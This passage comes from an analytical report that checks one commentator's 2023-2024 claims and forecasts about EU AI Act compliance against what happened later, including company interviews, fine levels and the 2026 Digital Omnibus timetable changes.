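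Constantin adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which suggests that their duties start before release. In 2023, Fuelle expected rules for a model's whole life cycle, and it is still unclear how early in that cycle the adopted rules begin to apply.

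## Did Fuelle think the Act could work, and how have her expectations held up?

Fuelle presented compliance with the AI Act as achievable for companies that started in time, and worth the effort. She never argued this at length, but she gave reasons across the two articles from 2023 and the July 2024 interview. Later evidence supports some of those reasons much better than others.

### Her case for complying

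Fuelle's first argument was about access to customers. In April 2023 she described a single market of 23 million companies and 450 million consumers, and presented efficient compliance as the way to "ensure seamless access to the world's largest trade bloc". She also wrongly called the EU the largest economy in the world (the US economy was larger), but her point doesn't depend on that. A large software company won't give up Europe to avoid some paperwork, though a small American vendor with two customers in Germany might.

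She also expected a "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules become global practice because companies find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere or because other governments copy the law. Her example was the GDPR, and in April 2023 she expected the Act to have a similar impact. A month later she was more careful. She predicted a significant effect on AI in regulated products, and thought the transparency rules would probably lead most websites and apps around the world to disclose their use of AI. She thought many local systems would hardly change.

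The high-risk rules, which would be the real test of this, don't apply yet. The Council of the EU still says only that the Act "could set a global standard". Critics think the effect is already fading. In an analysis for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova argue that worries about competitiveness and pressure from Washington are pulling the EU towards the looser American approach. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to EU digital rules. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), from a Polish foreign policy institute, argues that EU rules lose influence abroad when the EU fails to carry them out at home. Both arguments are about politics, and neither includes a count of the companies or governments that have followed the Act.

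In her interview with the Responsible AI Institute, Fuelle called trust "a competitive differentiator for global enterprises" and said that good AI governance makes a brand more trustworthy. She gave no example of a company that had won customers this way. She also said that Credo AI helps companies build "non-brittle" governance structures that let them operate in several markets and jurisdictions, which is easier to check. Much of the work does carry over between jurisdictions, although an EU declaration of conformity is not much use in Texas. An inventory of AI systems, with a named person responsible for each, is useful under almost any law.

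### What companies say

In autumn 2025, the German researchers Hacker, Kilian and Costas asked companies and civil society groups how they were coping with the Act. Their study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study is good evidence of which problems exist, but poor evidence of how common they are.

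Most participants welcomed the Act's aims, and some of the companies expressed views much like Fuelle's. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which works in HR, said her company had started its risk analyses and testing early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Larger companies in particular had begun to set up formal compliance systems.

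Others didn't know how to proceed. Tiplu, which already has to meet the EU's medical device rules, didn't know how it would be audited under the Act. Its head of compliance couldn't tell which work the company already had to do and which it should postpone. Companies also struggled to work out whether their systems were high-risk, what to document, and who was responsible when several firms had contributed to one product.

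The bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and the German banking supervisor's risk rules at about 90%. Fuelle could have cited that figure, because it suggests that one governance system can meet much of what both sets of rules require. But N26 was complaining that it expected to document the same things twice. Her argument probably holds for the controls themselves, but much less for the paperwork that proves they exist.

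#### Costs and small firms

None of Fuelle's signed articles estimates what compliance costs or discusses the position of small companies. The closest she came was saying that compliance takes "time and effort". This is a serious omission, because she argues that compliance is worthwhile. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it now needed an extra round of compliance and legal review each time it developed something. Interviewees also said that companies might avoid high-risk products, or weigh the risk and deliberately break the rules. A company that drops a high-risk product has decided that access to the EU market isn't worth the burden of complying, at least for that product.

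Compliance as a competitive advantage also came up in the interviews, but the researchers grouped it under unequal conditions, alongside the burden on small firms. If trust does attract customers, the companies that benefit most may be those that can already afford a compliance department.

The Act lets small companies use simplified technical documentation, and the 2026 amendment extended this to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

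Figures on the cost of individual duties are scarce and not very reliable. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) cites two estimates from the Commission's proposal for that amendment. The Commission estimated that dropping the AI literacy duty would save companies €222.75 million a year in total, and that dropping one registration duty would save €100 per company. Legislators softened the first duty and simplified the second instead, so the real savings are presumably smaller. The centre also objects that the Commission counted savings but ignored new costs, such as the extra work for authorities that no longer have a register to consult.

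### Her forecasts

Fuelle made five predictions in 2023 that events have since settled.

| What she expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A vote in the Parliament on 26 April 2023 | Two committees voted on 11 May, by 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions |
| A final text by December 2023 | The institutions reached a provisional agreement that month; the Council adopted the law on 21 May 2024 |
| Enforcement "as soon as 2025" | The first bans applied from February 2025 and most fines from August 2025, but the main high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 |
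| Fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% |
| An AI Liability Directive that would make non-compliance costlier | The Commission withdrew its proposal |

The delay in the committee vote hardly matters, and Fuelle had written that momentum was strong whatever the exact date. Her December forecast was right about the political deal, but companies' lawyers needed the published law, which didn't come until the summer of 2024.

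Of Fuelle's forecasts, the one for 2025 is the most likely to have misled someone. It was correct for the bans, and Matheson confirms that fines for breaking them became possible in August 2025. But Fuelle addressed her article to companies "using AI in any form", and few of those use AI for anything the Act bans. She had also mentioned a two-year implementation phase, which turned out to be the Act's general rule. The law entered into force in August 2024, so the two years ran to August 2026.

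The final maximum fine, which FII Institute calls "staggering", is higher than the draft figure she used, but it applies only to banned practices. For most breaches involving high-risk systems, her FAQ gave a maximum of 4% of turnover, while the adopted law sets it at 3%. Her claim that the Act would bring higher fines than the GDPR, whose maximum is 4%, is therefore true for a company that runs a banned social scoring system but not for one that neglects the oversight of its résumé-screening tool.

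#### The liability directive

Her weakest forecast was about liability. The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Because the directive would have used the Act's definitions, Fuelle expected a company that neglected its documentation under the Act to face a greater risk of losing in court. She saw this as another reason to comply, besides the fines.

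The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that the withdrawal was one of the shortcomings of the EU's approach. Companies can still face claims under national law, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software. But the directive deals with harm such as injury and property damage, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a biased tool would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

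### How the calendar changed

Fuelle's articles predate the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, with a start in August 2028 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

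This table compares the original Article 113, as it appears in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions*, with the dates in the Official Journal of the European Union and the timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| GPAI duties, national authorities, most fines | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
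| Fines for GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
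| GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that heard only that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could easily have missed the two deadlines on 2 December 2026.

Legislators' main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. They said this had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in 2026, only five had formally notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more were awaiting a final national decision.

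The Commission was also late with its guidance. It published guidelines on the first bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. A company that followed Fuelle's advice to prepare early often had no official guidance to work from.

That problem may well return. The Commission now has until August 2027 to finish its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, four months before the rules for hiring tools begin. Its guidance on monitoring these systems after they are sold is due a month later.

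#### What the delay costs the public

The legislators say the amendment doesn't reduce protection. But the EU's data protection bodies warned that later dates could affect fundamental rights, and the Jacques Delors Centre criticises the Commission for not assessing what the delay would mean for individuals. For job applicants, the delay means 16 more months in which the Act doesn't require the vendor of a screening tool to check its training data, or the employer to have a competent person oversee the tool. Data protection and equality law still apply.

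Some campaigners also dispute who is to blame for the delays. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told the Bertelsmann researchers that many of them were closely linked to companies. He found it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for companies to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the law.

### Was it still right to start early?

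In one respect the delay makes Fuelle's advice look worse. Companies that worked towards August 2026 spent money sooner than they had to, and the Jacques Delors Centre warned that some might have to pay again to adapt to the changes. PISM adds that European companies lost the predictable rules they had invested in and a possible head start over competitors. Companies that waited will have more guidance. They may also avoid the high-risk requirements, because a provider can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting them if the system is lawfully on the market before the new date and its design doesn't change significantly.

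The opposing view is that most of the early work was needed anyway. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the amendment doesn't suspend duties that already apply, and advises companies not to let the extra time slow them down. A company has to list its AI systems before it can tell whether it uses banned AI or has to label its chatbot. The requirements for high-risk systems also stayed much the same. A vendor that frequently updates its product can't count on the exemption for older systems, because a significant redesign would end it.

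The second answer is the stronger one for the advice Fuelle gave with Gamboa in 2024, to classify systems and set up governance, because neither step depends on technical standards. It is less convincing for her April 2023 advice that companies be ready to be "fully compliant" as soon as possible. The law was still a draft, and the rules for hiring tools were more than four and a half years away. A company that tried to assemble a complete conformity file then would have had to redo much of it.

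### Her employer's interest

Credo AI's commercial interest may partly explain what Fuelle left out, because a vendor has little reason to raise subjects such as cost, small firms and the option of waiting. Most of her forecasting errors also made compliance seem more urgent than it was.

But she took the fines from the Commission's draft, and she underestimated the highest one. Her dates matched the political timetable then, so ordinary optimism explains them about as well as salesmanship does. Her claim that companies can comply also has support from Empion, which had no obvious reason to help sell governance software. Her claim about trust has no such support, so it deserves the most doubt.

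Her current employer, Scale AI, has a commercial interest in AI testing. In *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (September 2026), Fuelle and Pan discuss the limits of current testing for the most advanced AI. They conclude, according to the summary in Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues & Analyses*, that the United States needs a national "AI assurance ecosystem". Their paper is about American policy, but the EU also relies on testing, particularly for models with systemic risk, so these limits would matter there too.

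No comment by Fuelle on the Digital Omnibus has turned up, although the Atlantic Council lists Bloomberg Law, Semafor and TechTarget among the outlets that have quoted her.
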